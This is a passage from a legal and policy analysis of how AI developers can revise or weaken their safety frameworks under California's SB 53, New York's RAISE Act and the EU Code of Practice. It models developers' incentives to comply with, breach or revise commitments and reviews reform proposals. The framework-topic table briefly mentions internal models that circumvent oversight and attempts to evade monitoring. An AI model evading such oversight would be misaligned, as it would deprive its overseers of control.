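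Both laws allow civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, far less than SB 53's $1 million, but courts can count many violations in a single case. In California's case against Johnson & Johnson over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, the courts counted individual communications, and in 2022 an appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million. If a developer sent a misleading safety claim to 100,000 customers, it could face far larger penalties under these older laws than under SB 53.

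If a developer honestly describes a change that weakens its framework, the Attorney General's only realistic argument is that the change is "unfair." California courts have not settled on one test for unfairness in consumer cases. Some weigh the practice's harm against its usefulness, some ask whether it conflicts with a policy the legislature has already adopted, and some apply the FTC's test from *Gateway*. The Attorney General could argue under any of these tests that removing a safeguard against mass casualties to save three weeks per release is unfair, even if the developer announces the removal honestly.

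The developer would answer with *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), in which the California Supreme Court held that plaintiffs may not use the Unfair Competition Law against conduct that the legislature has permitted. SB 53 lets developers modify their frameworks under certain conditions. But the court also held that a statute must actually bar the claim or clearly permit the conduct, not merely fail to prohibit it. SB 53 clearly permits a developer to change the text of its framework, but it does not clearly permit every release that the new text would allow, and section 5(c) suggests that other law still governs those releases. The Attorney General therefore has a respectable but untested argument, and would still have to prove that the particular weakening was unfair. If the claim succeeded, a court could order the developer to restore the safeguard.

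## How weak can a framework become and still satisfy the law?

The Attorney General would have less need of an unfairness claim if SB 53 itself kept frameworks from becoming too weak. The disclosure-only reading assumes that it does not. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation makes the same point as a criticism of the law in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). It writes that nothing in SB 53 prevents a company from saying in effect that "we do essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks, and that a company can discard a commitment by publishing an updated policy. The group is right that commitments are easy to drop, but a framework of "essentially nothing" would probably violate the act, even though the minimum it sets is very low.

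### What must a framework cover?

The California Legislature required each framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics. The right-hand column below lists the thinnest answers a hypothetical company could plausibly give.

| Required topic | A thin answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Incorporating national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices | "We read new standards once a year and adopt the ones we find useful." |
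| 2. Defining and assessing the thresholds that show whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk | "A model is potentially dangerous if it scores above 95 per cent on our weapons and hacking tests." |
| 3. Applying mitigations based on those assessments | "Above that score, we add a filter that blocks questions about weapons and hacking." |
| 4. Reviewing assessments and mitigations when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house | "A manager reads the scores and tries out the filter first." |
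| 5. Using third parties to assess risks and mitigations | "We do not use third parties." |
| 6. Revisiting and updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report | "We reread this document every January. A model needs a new report when we give it a new version number." |
| 7. Securing unreleased model weights | "Staff need a password to reach them." |
| 8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | "Staff tell their manager, who decides what to do." |
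| 9. Instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation | "The chief executive is responsible for this document." |
| 10. Assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including models that circumvent oversight | "We run the same tests first, and search the logs every month for attempts to evade monitoring." |

This one-page framework is extremely weak. The company could release a model that scored 94 per cent with no filter, and no outsider would have examined it. But each answer describes what the company does, and the list of topics requires only a description. Similarly, if a city required restaurants to post a notice describing how they clean their kitchens, "We mop on Fridays" would comply even if the kitchen was dirty.

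"We do not use third parties" is the answer most open to challenge, because the topic is "using" them. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July 2025 version of the bill would have made developers describe "the extent to which, and how" they would do so, which allowed for no use at all. The Attorney General could argue that by removing "extent", legislators made some use compulsory. That reading is unlikely, because the committee's September analysis lists simpler disclosure requirements among the changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. Legislators also kept "extent" in the rules on transparency reports, in which developers must state "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

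### Does the text imply a minimum standard?

Several passages in SB 53 suggest that a framework must be more than a list of answers. The definition is the most useful of these to the Attorney General. It requires protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, and the word "and" means that a framework needs all three. A company that published "We do essentially nothing" would not have published a framework, because that statement contains no protocols. A company that promised to test its models but had no plan for responding to the results would fail too. The duties to "implement" and "comply with" the framework support the same reading, since a company can't implement a document that gives it nothing to do.

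The one-page framework passes this test unless "to mitigate" means that the protocols must work. In ordinary English it does not mean that, since a plan to lose weight is still a plan if it fails. But if an internal email showed that the company chose 95 per cent because none of its models could ever reach it, the Attorney General could argue that the threshold was a sham and never a protocol to assess anything.

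The act enforces this minimum by penalizing companies that fail to publish "a compliant document." A company whose framework covered only seven of the ten topics would owe a penalty even if it followed that framework perfectly. But "compliant" means meeting the act's other requirements, so the word doesn't determine how strong a safeguard must be.

SB 53's instruction to construe the act liberally helps the Attorney General more against vague frameworks than against weak ones. A vague framework defeats the act's purpose of informing readers, but a weak one can still serve that purpose if it discloses a poor practice clearly, as in "We do not use third parties."

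The remaining passage is the finding that safety depends partly on developers taking "due care". The natural reading is that legislators thought safety would need careful conduct in addition to the transparency they were requiring. The Attorney General could argue from this finding that a framework must reflect due care, but a finding does not create a duty on its own, and the penalty clause does not mention care.

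The case that the act sets no minimum standard of safety is stronger. The committee stated that the bill prescribed no particular standards. The act does mention the quality of disclosures in its rules on transparency reports, but there it says that matching or exceeding industry best practice is "encouraged, but not required". A company facing a penalty could also fairly object that it had no way to know how strong a safeguard had to be, because the act contains no measure of strength.

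SB 53 sets a minimum for what a framework contains, but not for how much protection it provides. A company needs real procedures for assessing, managing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and it must describe its approach to every required topic.

New York raises that minimum by requiring detail, so "A manager reads the scores" would probably fail there. The company could fix this by writing 20 pages about its weak test, including the number of questions, the marking scheme and the manager's job title. The safeguard would be no better, but the company would have to follow every detail, and the Attorney General could seek a penalty if the company marked the test more generously than promised.

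### How does one commitment change over five versions?

The loss of detail matters even when a framework stays above the legal minimum, as a promise of outside testing shows. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that draws on European rules and SB 53, includes a commitment to give independent evaluators access to a developer's most capable models, including versions with minimal safeguards. Suppose a company starts with a similar promise and rewrites it four times.

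| Wording | Enough for a framework? | What could still breach it |
|---|---|---|
| "Before each release, an independent laboratory will test the model for three weeks, using a version with minimal safeguards. We will not release the model until we have the laboratory's report." | Yes | A two-week test; access only to the version with full safeguards; release before the report arrives |
| "An independent laboratory will test each model before release." | Yes in California; New York may require more detail | No test, or a test by the company's own subsidiary |
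| "Outside experts will test each model that we judge significantly more dangerous than our earlier ones." | Yes in California; doubtful in New York unless the company explains how it judges | Releasing a model untested after judging it significantly more dangerous; never making the judgement |
| "We aim to have outside experts test our most capable models." | Probably in California; doubtful in New York | Making no attempt to arrange a test |
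| "We consider outside testing where appropriate." | Probably in California; probably not in New York | Never considering it |

If the company gives a laboratory two days with a fully safeguarded model, it breaches only the original wording. If it judges a new model far more dangerous than the last but skips outside testing to save time, it breaches the first three versions. Under "we aim to", the company could reply that it had tried to find a laboratory but had run out of time. Under "we consider", it would only need to have discussed outside testing for five minutes.

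The evidence also becomes harder to find. The Attorney General could prove a breach of the three-week promise with a contract and the relevant dates. Proving a breach of a promise that depends on the company's judgement would require internal risk assessments, and perhaps proof that the company did not believe them. To prove a breach of "we consider", the state would have to show that nobody at the company ever considered outside testing. Even that might not be enough, because "where appropriate" could apply to the considering as well as the testing, and the company could argue that considering it was not appropriate.

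A court that read SB 53 liberally might reject the last wording as too vague but accept "We do not use third parties", which offers less safety but more information. The company would still have a good argument that its approach is to decide case by case. That argument would be much weaker if the entire framework were written this way. A document that promised to "consider" thresholds, mitigations and security "where appropriate" would contain no identifiable procedure, and would probably not meet the definition of a framework.

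### Can a developer avoid the revision rules by starting vague?

The company that began with the three-week promise had to publish a new framework and a justification for each rewrite, because each change would matter to an informed reader. A competitor that wrote "We consider outside testing where appropriate" in its first framework now has the same weak duty, but it has never had to publish a justification because it has never changed its framework.

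The competitor can also weaken its practice without revising its framework. It might give an outside laboratory three weeks with its January model and two days with its March model, then release its June model with no outside test. It considered outside testing each time, so it followed its framework. The 30-day rule applies to changes in the framework, so the competitor had no change to publish unless it had written its testing practice into other protocols that formed part of the framework.

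Vague wording is a more serious problem for the adherence duty than free revision. A developer that revises a specific promise at least has to tell the public, but one that has made a vague promise can drop the safeguard and keep the text. OpenAI already has much of this freedom, because its compliance framework says it "may" consult outside experts. The company that makes the clearest promise also takes on the greatest legal risk, which is the opposite of the incentive the legislature might have wanted.

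The transparency report limits the damage, because the competitor must summarise third-party involvement for every new model. Its June report would have to disclose that no outside evaluators took part, and readers could compare it with January's and see that the safeguard had gone. Claiming otherwise would break the misstatement rule, but if the company reported accurately, the Attorney General would have no breach of the framework to pursue.

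An early version of New York's RAISE Act, Senate print 6953-A, addressed this problem directly by requiring a developer to state its compliance requirements in enough detail for the developer or a third party "to readily ascertain" whether it had followed them. The three-week promise would meet that standard, but "we consider outside testing where appropriate" would not. The same draft required a yearly independent audit. Legislators removed both provisions before they passed the bill in June 2025. The closest substitute in the current law is the requirement of detail, but a developer can describe a discretionary process at length without giving anyone a way to check the outcome.

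### What minimum standard did New York remove?

The bill that passed in June still had a minimum standard of safety. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) contained three separate requirements:

- A developer's protocol had to describe "reasonable protections and procedures" that would appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm if the developer implemented them successfully.
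- Before deploying a model, the developer had to implement "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm".
- The developer could not deploy a model at all "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm".

"Critical harm" meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from certain weapons or from AI conduct that would be a serious crime if a human committed it. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, and the Attorney General could also seek an injunction.

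Under this text, the company could have rewritten its promise of outside testing any number of times without changing the ban on unreasonable deployment. Suppose it released a model without an outside test, and the model gave expert help with a biological weapon. If any competent laboratory would have discovered that capability, the Attorney General could have argued that the release created an unreasonable risk, whatever the latest protocol said. Keeping a dangerous model in-house would not always have avoided the ban, because "deploy" also included a developer's own use of a model, except for training, development, evaluation and legal compliance.

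The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) lists the ban under "Strict Liability" as a key difference from SB 53. The label is partly right because the ban applied regardless of what the developer knew or intended. But the Attorney General would still have had to show that the risk was "unreasonable", a term the bill did not define. A court would probably have weighed the danger against the model's benefits and the cost of better safeguards.

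When Governor Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, she objected that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine reports. Her objection fairly described the ban on unreasonable risk. In November, Americans for Responsible Innovation had held up the RAISE Act as an example of the standards that SB 53 lacked. Legislators kept none of the three requirements when they repealed the original article in March 2026, which left New York's law without those standards too.

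The repeal is the best evidence that New York law does not impose a safety standard. A court can hardly read the words "manage, assess, and mitigate" as a ban on unreasonable risk when legislators had an express ban and removed it. But the repeal does not show that a framework may be empty, because the new article still requires actual protocols and a detailed description.

The office in New York's Department of Financial Services could use its rulemaking power to require more detail in frameworks. It could probably require every framework to specify who conducts outside tests and how long they last. A rule that made outside tests compulsory would be much easier to challenge, because the further requirements listed in *A. 9449*, the New York State Assembly's version of the amendment, all concern reporting and publication rather than the strength of safeguards.

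### How does the European Union treat a weakened framework?

The European Union has kept a minimum standard, though in a voluntary code. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs the chapter on safety and security commits to a "state-of-the-art" framework meant to ensure that its models' systemic risks are acceptable. The Code's definition of "state-of-the-art", quoted in the METR template, goes beyond best practice. The framework must set out tiers of risk, explain and justify how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable, and describe in general terms the safeguards that each tier would require.

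Under the Code, a signatory may rewrite its framework without permission, but the new version must be at least state of the art. The company must record every update in a changelog, with a version number, the date, and how and why the text changed. It must also give the European AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, unredacted access to the new version within five business days of confirming it. In California, the company must publish the new text within 30 days, possibly with redactions, and no agency receives a copy.

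Signatories must also assess their own frameworks at least every 12 months after a model reaches the market, and sooner if they have reason to believe that events have materially undermined the framework's adequacy or their adherence to it. The assessment covers whether the safeguards still suit the risks and lists each departure from the framework, with the reasons. SB 53 does not specify what a developer must examine in its yearly review.

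A company that replaced its three-week outside test with "We consider outside testing where appropriate" would therefore have more to explain in Europe. The AI Office would see the old and new wording, the date and the stated reason. It could ask how the new text was still state of the art if other leading developers continued to use outside laboratories. Cost would not be a good enough answer, but the company might show that its own methods were equally good, since the Code recognises alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently.

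The wording of a framework also matters less under the Code because a separate commitment governs the decision to proceed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) says that signatories base their decisions about developing, releasing and using a model on whether they consider its systemic risks acceptable. This resembles New York's former ban, except that the company judges the risk by its own criteria. A developer with lenient criteria could accept a risk that a regulator would not. The METR template notes that the Code does not prescribe the template's sample risk tiers or their safeguards.

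Companies may also decline to sign the Code and comply with the AI Act in another way. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that the Commission's enforcement powers, which include requesting information, accessing models and recalling them, began on 2 August 2026. To use those powers against a weak framework, the Commission needs people who can tell whether a safeguard is state of the art. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and asked the Commission to pay and recruit more competitively.

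A developer could bind itself to the European standard in California by promising in its compliance framework to keep its safeguards state of the art. The adherence duty would then cover that promise, and the Attorney General could challenge a safeguard that was no longer state of the art. The developer could later delete the promise, and SB 53 would require it to publish the new text and a justification.

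## Should developers be free to revise, and what could limit them?

A developer in California or New York may weaken almost any safeguard in its framework, as long as it keeps some procedure on every required topic and publishes the change with a justification. Good arguments support some freedom to revise, but less than the legislatures granted.

### Why let developers revise freely?

The main reason to let developers revise their frameworks is that nobody yet knows how to measure these risks well. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Newsom requested when he vetoed SB 1047, pointed to a "lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation". It advised policymakers to be ready to replace a threshold's metric as well as its value. That advice was about the thresholds that decide which developers a law covers, but the same reasoning applies to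 the capability thresholds in a framework. Researchers may discredit a test months after a developer adopts it. If the developer had to keep using that test, it could hold back a safe model or fail to detect a dangerous one.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, in a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench ineffective policies, while those that wait may leave society exposed. The American Enterprise Institute similarly calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington research institute CSIS, lists a regularly updated safety framework as part of an emerging global baseline.

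These are mostly arguments against writing technical details into statutes, which take a long time to amend, whereas a developer can amend its own framework in an afternoon. Someone can consistently believe that the state should not choose a company's thresholds and that the company should keep its chosen thresholds for at least six months.

The argument that the science is changing also supports only some revisions. It justifies dropping a test that doesn't work, but SB 53 makes it just as easy to drop a working test because it costs too much. Speed matters more for adding safeguards than for removing them, because a developer that discovers a new danger may need a filter that day. Removal is occasionally urgent too, as when a faulty filter stops poison control centres from using a model to identify a toxin.

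Another argument for free revision is that people promise less when they can't take a promise back. A developer might adopt a strict threshold for a year if it can relax it later, but refuse to adopt it permanently. This is plausible, though free revision has not produced particularly strict frameworks so far. OpenAI knew it could change its compliance framework at will, and still left itself wide discretion in the text. Developers already have a legal reason to prefer vague promises, and any proposal to limit revision has to address the risk of strengthening that preference.

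Finally, openly withdrawing a promise is better than leaving one in place that nobody will keep, because people who know it is gone can stop relying on it and look for protection elsewhere. Williams and Freund came to support version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy partly for this reason. But some promises go unkept only because nobody can enforce them, and in those cases enforcement would protect the public better than open withdrawal.

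### What goes wrong when commitments are easy to drop?

A company will usually keep a cheap and useful test even if the law doesn't require it, so a safety commitment makes the most difference when keeping it is expensive. A right to revise therefore matters most for the safeguards that a company has the strongest financial reason to remove.

Anthropic recognised this problem in December 2025, when it wrote that SB 53 would keep developers from quietly abandoning commitments "once models get more capable, or as competition intensifies". Two months later, it dropped the pause commitment from its voluntary policy, with competition as its main reason.

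Anthropic's claim is more accurate than this sequence suggests, because the same sentence refers to "transparency practices" that responsible laboratories already followed. While SB 53 is in force, a large developer must keep publishing a framework and reports on its new models. The claim is weaker for the safeguards themselves, which a developer may still drop if it does so publicly. Dropping them publicly is better than deleting them silently if customers, staff or legislators respond to the news.

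Developers can reply that cost is a legitimate reason to drop a safeguard, because money spent on an expensive test that finds nothing could go toward better security. That is true, but the developer itself judges how useful the test is, and it saves money if it decides the test isn't very useful.

Competition makes the problem worse. Two developers might both promise an outside test and plan to release similar models in the same week. If one drops the test and releases a month early, it may win customers from the other. The second developer can then drop its own test and truthfully give as its justification that its competitor no longer does one. Neither model would get an outside test, even though both developers may have preferred a market in which everyone tested.

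Developers can also imitate each other's improvements. OpenAI and Google published safety frameworks within nine months of Anthropic's first policy, before any law required them to. Bommasani and colleagues expect transparency to encourage competition and public trust, which could reward the more careful company. However, developers made those early promises when the most expensive safeguards still seemed far off. Customers may also prefer the company that releases sooner, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who are not its customers.

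The remaining objection is that outsiders can't plan around a commitment that may disappear. A hospital that signs a three-year contract because an outside laboratory tests every model has no assurance that the testing will continue into the second year. The hospital could make testing a term of the contract, but the general public has no such contract. Legislators take a similar risk if they decide against a stricter law because the current frameworks look adequate. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026), which scored SB 53 against ten governance principles and found only partial or vague alignment, asks whether regulation centred on disclosure is enough for catastrophic risk. Disclosure probably isn't enough for promises that a developer may withdraw at any time, because it protects people only if someone who learns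 of a change can act on it.

### Which choice costs a developer least?

A simple example shows how far the present penalty can influence a developer. It rests on these assumptions:

- The developer's framework promises an outside test, which delays a release by 30 days.
- Each day of delay costs $5 million in profit that the developer never recovers.
- Skipping the test counts as one violation, and California always discovers it and collects the maximum penalty of $1 million.
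- Revising the framework costs only the time it takes to write a justification, which is close to nothing.

Complying costs $150 million, because it delays the developer by 30 days at $5 million a day. Breaching the framework costs $1 million, less than the cost of five hours' delay, and revising it first costs almost nothing. The penalty therefore gives the developer a reason to revise the framework before skipping the test, but hardly any reason to do the test. To cancel the gain from a breach, the penalty would have to be $150 million if the state caught every breach, and $600 million if it caught one in four.

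#### Adding reputation

A developer may also lose customers, staff or investors if it weakens or breaches its framework. Suppose that publishing a weaker framework costs it $40 million in lost business, that a breach costs it $200 million if it becomes public, because people react more strongly to a broken promise than to a withdrawn one, and that only one breach in four becomes public. These invented figures show which quantities matter.

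Revising now costs $40 million. Breaching has a one-in-four chance of being exposed and costing $201 million, an expected cost of about $50 million, so revising is still the cheapest choice. If the chance of exposure fell below about 20 per cent, breaching would become cheaper than revising. Complying would be cheaper than revising only if the public reaction to an honest weakening of the framework cost more than $150 million.

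The result depends on the length of the delay. If the test took only five days, complying would cost $25 million and be the cheapest choice. Publicity can therefore protect a moderately expensive safeguard if enough people care about losing it, but it does little for a very expensive one.

#### Adding repeated violations

A developer that releases four models a year would pay $600 million for the delays. If it skipped the test each time, California could collect $4 million. Once New York's law is in force, that state could collect up to $10 million more: $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the other three. The combined $14 million is about 2% of the $600 million the developer would save.

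A court might instead count each of the 30 days as a separate violation, in which case a single skipped test could cost up to $30 million in California and $88 million in New York. The total, $118 million, is still less than the cost of one delay. The cost of revising per release also falls with each later release, because one justification covers them all.

Other remedies could be more powerful. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that California, in its November suit, asked for OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations. If a court made a developer surrender the $150 million it gained by skipping a test, the developer would have no financial reason to skip it. But a developer that had first deleted its promise to run the test would not have broken SB 53. The state would then need another basis for the order, such as the untested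 argument that weakening a framework can be unfair even when the developer is honest about it.

The example leaves out the safeguard's value to the developer. A company whose model contributed to a disaster could face ruinous lawsuits, and might keep a $150 million test if it expected the test to prevent larger losses. That incentive is weaker than it should be, because most of the harm would fall on other people and a company can't lose more than it is worth.

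### How would different limits change that choice?

Only the rules vary in the table; the developer and the reputational harm it faces stay the same. An audit is a yearly outside check that finds nine in ten breaches. Under the waiting period, the old framework stays binding for 30 days after the developer publishes a new one. The table assumes that the developer decides to drop the test only when the model is otherwise ready for release.

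| Rule | Comply | Breach | Revise | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current law | $150 million | $50 million | $40 million | Revise |
| Audit | $150 million | $181 million | $40 million | Revise |
| Waiting period | $150 million | $50 million | $190 million | Breach |
| Ban on dropping the test | $150 million | $50 million | Not possible | Breach |
| Audit and waiting period | $150 million | $181 million | $190 million | Comply |
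| Audit and ban on dropping the test | $150 million | $181 million | Not possible | Comply |

In this example, the developer runs the test only if the law both requires an audit and limits revision. An audit alone leaves the safeguard as easy to remove as before, and a limit on revision alone makes a secret breach more tempting. A much higher penalty could replace the audit, but it would have to be high enough to make up for undiscovered breaches.

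#### Advance notice

The mildest reform would require a developer to publish a weaker framework before acting on it. This would add little burden for honest developers, who already have to publish the text within 30 days. It would also settle which version applies in the meantime and prevent a developer from using a backdated memo to excuse a lapse. Employees and customers could object before a release, when the developer might still change its mind. But with only a notice requirement, the developer could give one day's notice and ignore every objection.

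#### A waiting period

A waiting period sets a minimum time between when a developer publishes a revised framework and when it takes effect. It works best against decisions made under pressure, when a model is finished and each day of delay costs money, but it does little against a developer that plans ahead. If the developer in the table published its new text a month before the model was ready, revising would again cost only $40 million.

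Legislators could close this gap by making changes that weaken a framework apply only to models whose training begins after the developer publishes those changes. That would stop a developer from raising a threshold after seeing that its new model had crossed the old one. But a developer might then have to run a useless test on a whole generation of models, so the rule would need an exception for safeguards that turn out to be ineffective or harmful. Additions to a framework could take effect immediately.

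#### Outside review of weakenings

An independent reviewer could publish an opinion on a revision that weakens a safety framework before the revision takes effect. Someone would first have to decide whether the revision weakens the framework, which is difficult when a developer ends outside tests and adds round-the-clock monitoring at the same time. Checking whether the developer's evidence supports its justification would be more manageable.

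Review has an advantage over the other limits because its effect depends on whether the developer's reasons are good. A favourable opinion would make it easier to drop a test that trials had shown to be useless, while an unfavourable one might raise the reputational cost well above $40 million if the developer only wanted to save time. A reviewer with a veto would need a standard for refusing a change.

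Reviewers with no ties to the industry would also be hard to find. One member of the Ziosi report's writing group has since joined Anthropic, another now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser to the report has joined OpenAI. That doesn't discredit their work, but it shows how few people have the necessary expertise.

#### A no-weakening rule

A stricter law could let developers strengthen their frameworks but not weaken them. Similarly, under section 402(o) of the US Clean Water Act, a renewed permit generally may not set weaker pollution limits than the old one, with exceptions that include new information and technical mistakes.

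The comparison also shows the weakness of such a rule for AI. A public agency sets the limits in a pollution permit, but a developer writes its own framework. If a developer that released four models a year could never withdraw the outside test, it would have to spend $600 million a year on the test even if it proved worthless. A sensible legal department would therefore keep the test out of the first version. The rule would hurt developers that had already made ambitious promises more than those that had promised nothing.

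#### Minimum standards set by the state

If the state required an outside test for every frontier model, a developer could still revise everything else in its framework. It could also do more than the minimum in one year and return to the minimum the next, so it would have less reason to fear making ambitious promises. It could no longer claim that it had to drop the test because its competitors had, since the same requirement would bind them.

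The difficulty, which the Carnegie report describes, is that the state may choose the wrong test and be slow to replace it. SB 1047 would have required reasonable care instead of specific tests. That standard could have risen as practice improved, but developers would have been less certain about what to do. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the legislator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, now says Newsom should have signed the earlier bill.

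### Which current proposals would restrict revision?

Several officials and legislators proposed new rules between September and December 2026. Few of the proposals mention framework revisions, but some would limit what a revision can achieve.

| Proposal or law | Would it restrict revision? | Would it check compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| California report of 18 November 2026 | Yes, below the state's baselines | Yes |
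| Keeping Human Control of AI Act (California bill) | Only on self-improving AI | It would verify monthly reports |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California, enacted) | No | Only if a developer chooses an audit |
| Illinois's audit requirement (enacted) | No | Yes |
| Khanna's and Sanders's federal proposals | Only by banning certain kinds of AI | Not their main purpose |
| Anthropic's outline for a federal law | No | It would penalise lying about compliance |

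#### California's November report

In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend stronger AI safety laws. The Government Operations Agency released its recommendations on 18 November after consulting four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Rob Reich of Stanford. According to the Governor of California's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state and "not companies themselves" should set baseline standards for all AI companies. Independent testers would examine models throughout training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and could cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems work on designing their own successors.

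The baselines would restrict revision more than any other current proposal. A developer that revised its framework to fall below a baseline would break the law, even if it published a justification. A baseline that required a specific safeguard for a defined capability would restrict developers more than one that said only "every developer must test for biological risk," which would let the company choose the threshold and the safeguards. The independent testing could also provide the check needed to make a limit on revision effective. The shutdown power would be separate from the framework, because the state could use it even against a developer that had kept every commitment in it.

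These are only recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to move quickly on legislation. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) quotes him as saying that trust comes from "verification, not pinky promises". If legislators adopted the recommendations on verification but not the baselines, developers would have more reason to keep their promises while those promises were in force, but could still withdraw them.

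#### The Keeping Human Control of AI Act

California's Attorney General and State Senator Josh Becker have proposed a more specific bill. Senator Josh Becker's *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*, a short video announcement, is dated 4 December, and Becker introduced the bill on 7 December, the first day of the legislative session. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes three main duties:

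- Leading developers would publish monthly reports on their most advanced models, showing how much computing power goes to safety and how much to making models more capable. Independent evaluators would verify the reports.
- Developers could devote only a limited share of their computing power to recursive self-improvement.
- They would have to wait before using a new model internally to train others.

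The Office of Emergency Services would review the limit and the wait every quarter. This answers much of the argument from changing science, because the rules could change four times a year without letting the developer decide when to relax them. Anthropic could not end a wait imposed by the bill, although it can end its own 14-day wait at any time.

The bill would let developers revise most of a framework, including promises about biological weapons filters. Readers of the monthly reports might still notice a weakening that the 30-day rule misses. For example, if a developer cut its spending on safety without changing a vague framework, they could see the share of computing power used for safety fall. Becker said the bill would cover the five fastest-moving laboratories, without naming them, and that the cost of the independent evaluation is still unsettled.

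California lawmakers also introduced a package on 7 December that would create safety standards, require emergency shutdown plans and place a moratorium on self-improving AI (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026). The safety standards could work like the November report's baselines if they apply to the risks that frameworks cover.

#### Audits in California and Illinois

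Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) report in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that Newsom had signed bills on independent audits by mid-September. Moses (2026) explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that these bills require little of developers. SB 813 creates a class of state-approved auditors called independent verification organisations, whose approval criteria are due by 1 May 2027. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence from 2029. Neither bill requires a developer to hire an auditor. A developer that volunteers for an audit under SB 813 gains some legal benefit, because a court may treat the audit as relevant to its liability for harm, though not as conclusive.

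These laws could still affect the adherence duty. If a developer promised in its framework that an approved organisation would check its compliance every year, skipping the check would be a violation. But the developer could delete that promise, so the audit would also depend on the developer's right to revise its framework.

Illinois has gone further by adding an audit requirement to its own frontier AI law. The American Enterprise Institute groups that law with California's and New York's because all three are built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2025 that Illinois was considering yearly third-party audits. An audit can reveal that a developer skipped a promised test, but if the developer has already removed the promise, the auditor will compare its conduct with the new text and find nothing wrong.

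The Carnegie report also focuses on verification. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They also treat the level of detail in frameworks as a choice the state has yet to make. More detail would make breaches easier to prove and revisions easier to spot, without limiting developers' freedom to revise.

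#### Federal proposals

Two proposals in Congress would ban certain kinds of AI instead of regulating frameworks. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill to ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. A developer could not avoid either ban by editing its framework, but it could still weaken its safeguards on any AI that remained legal.

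Anthropic's outline for a federal law is much closer to SB 53. It would require the largest developers to publish a framework and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers, and keep standards "flexible" and "lightweight". It would also make it illegal for a laboratory to lie about complying with its framework. SB 53 also requires developers to comply with their frameworks, but the published summary of Anthropic's outline does not list that duty. Under that wording, a developer could skip a promised test without changing its framework, and avoid liability by admitting it.

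The federal outcome matters because new state limits will take time. Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the January after they pass, so one passed in 2027 would normally start in January 2028 unless two-thirds of legislators voted for an earlier date. A Justice Department task force is also targeting the state's AI laws. Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum that states may exceed. If Congress instead adopted something like Anthropic's outline and overrode state law, developers would no longer be legally required to follow their frameworks or be bound by any new state limits on changing them.
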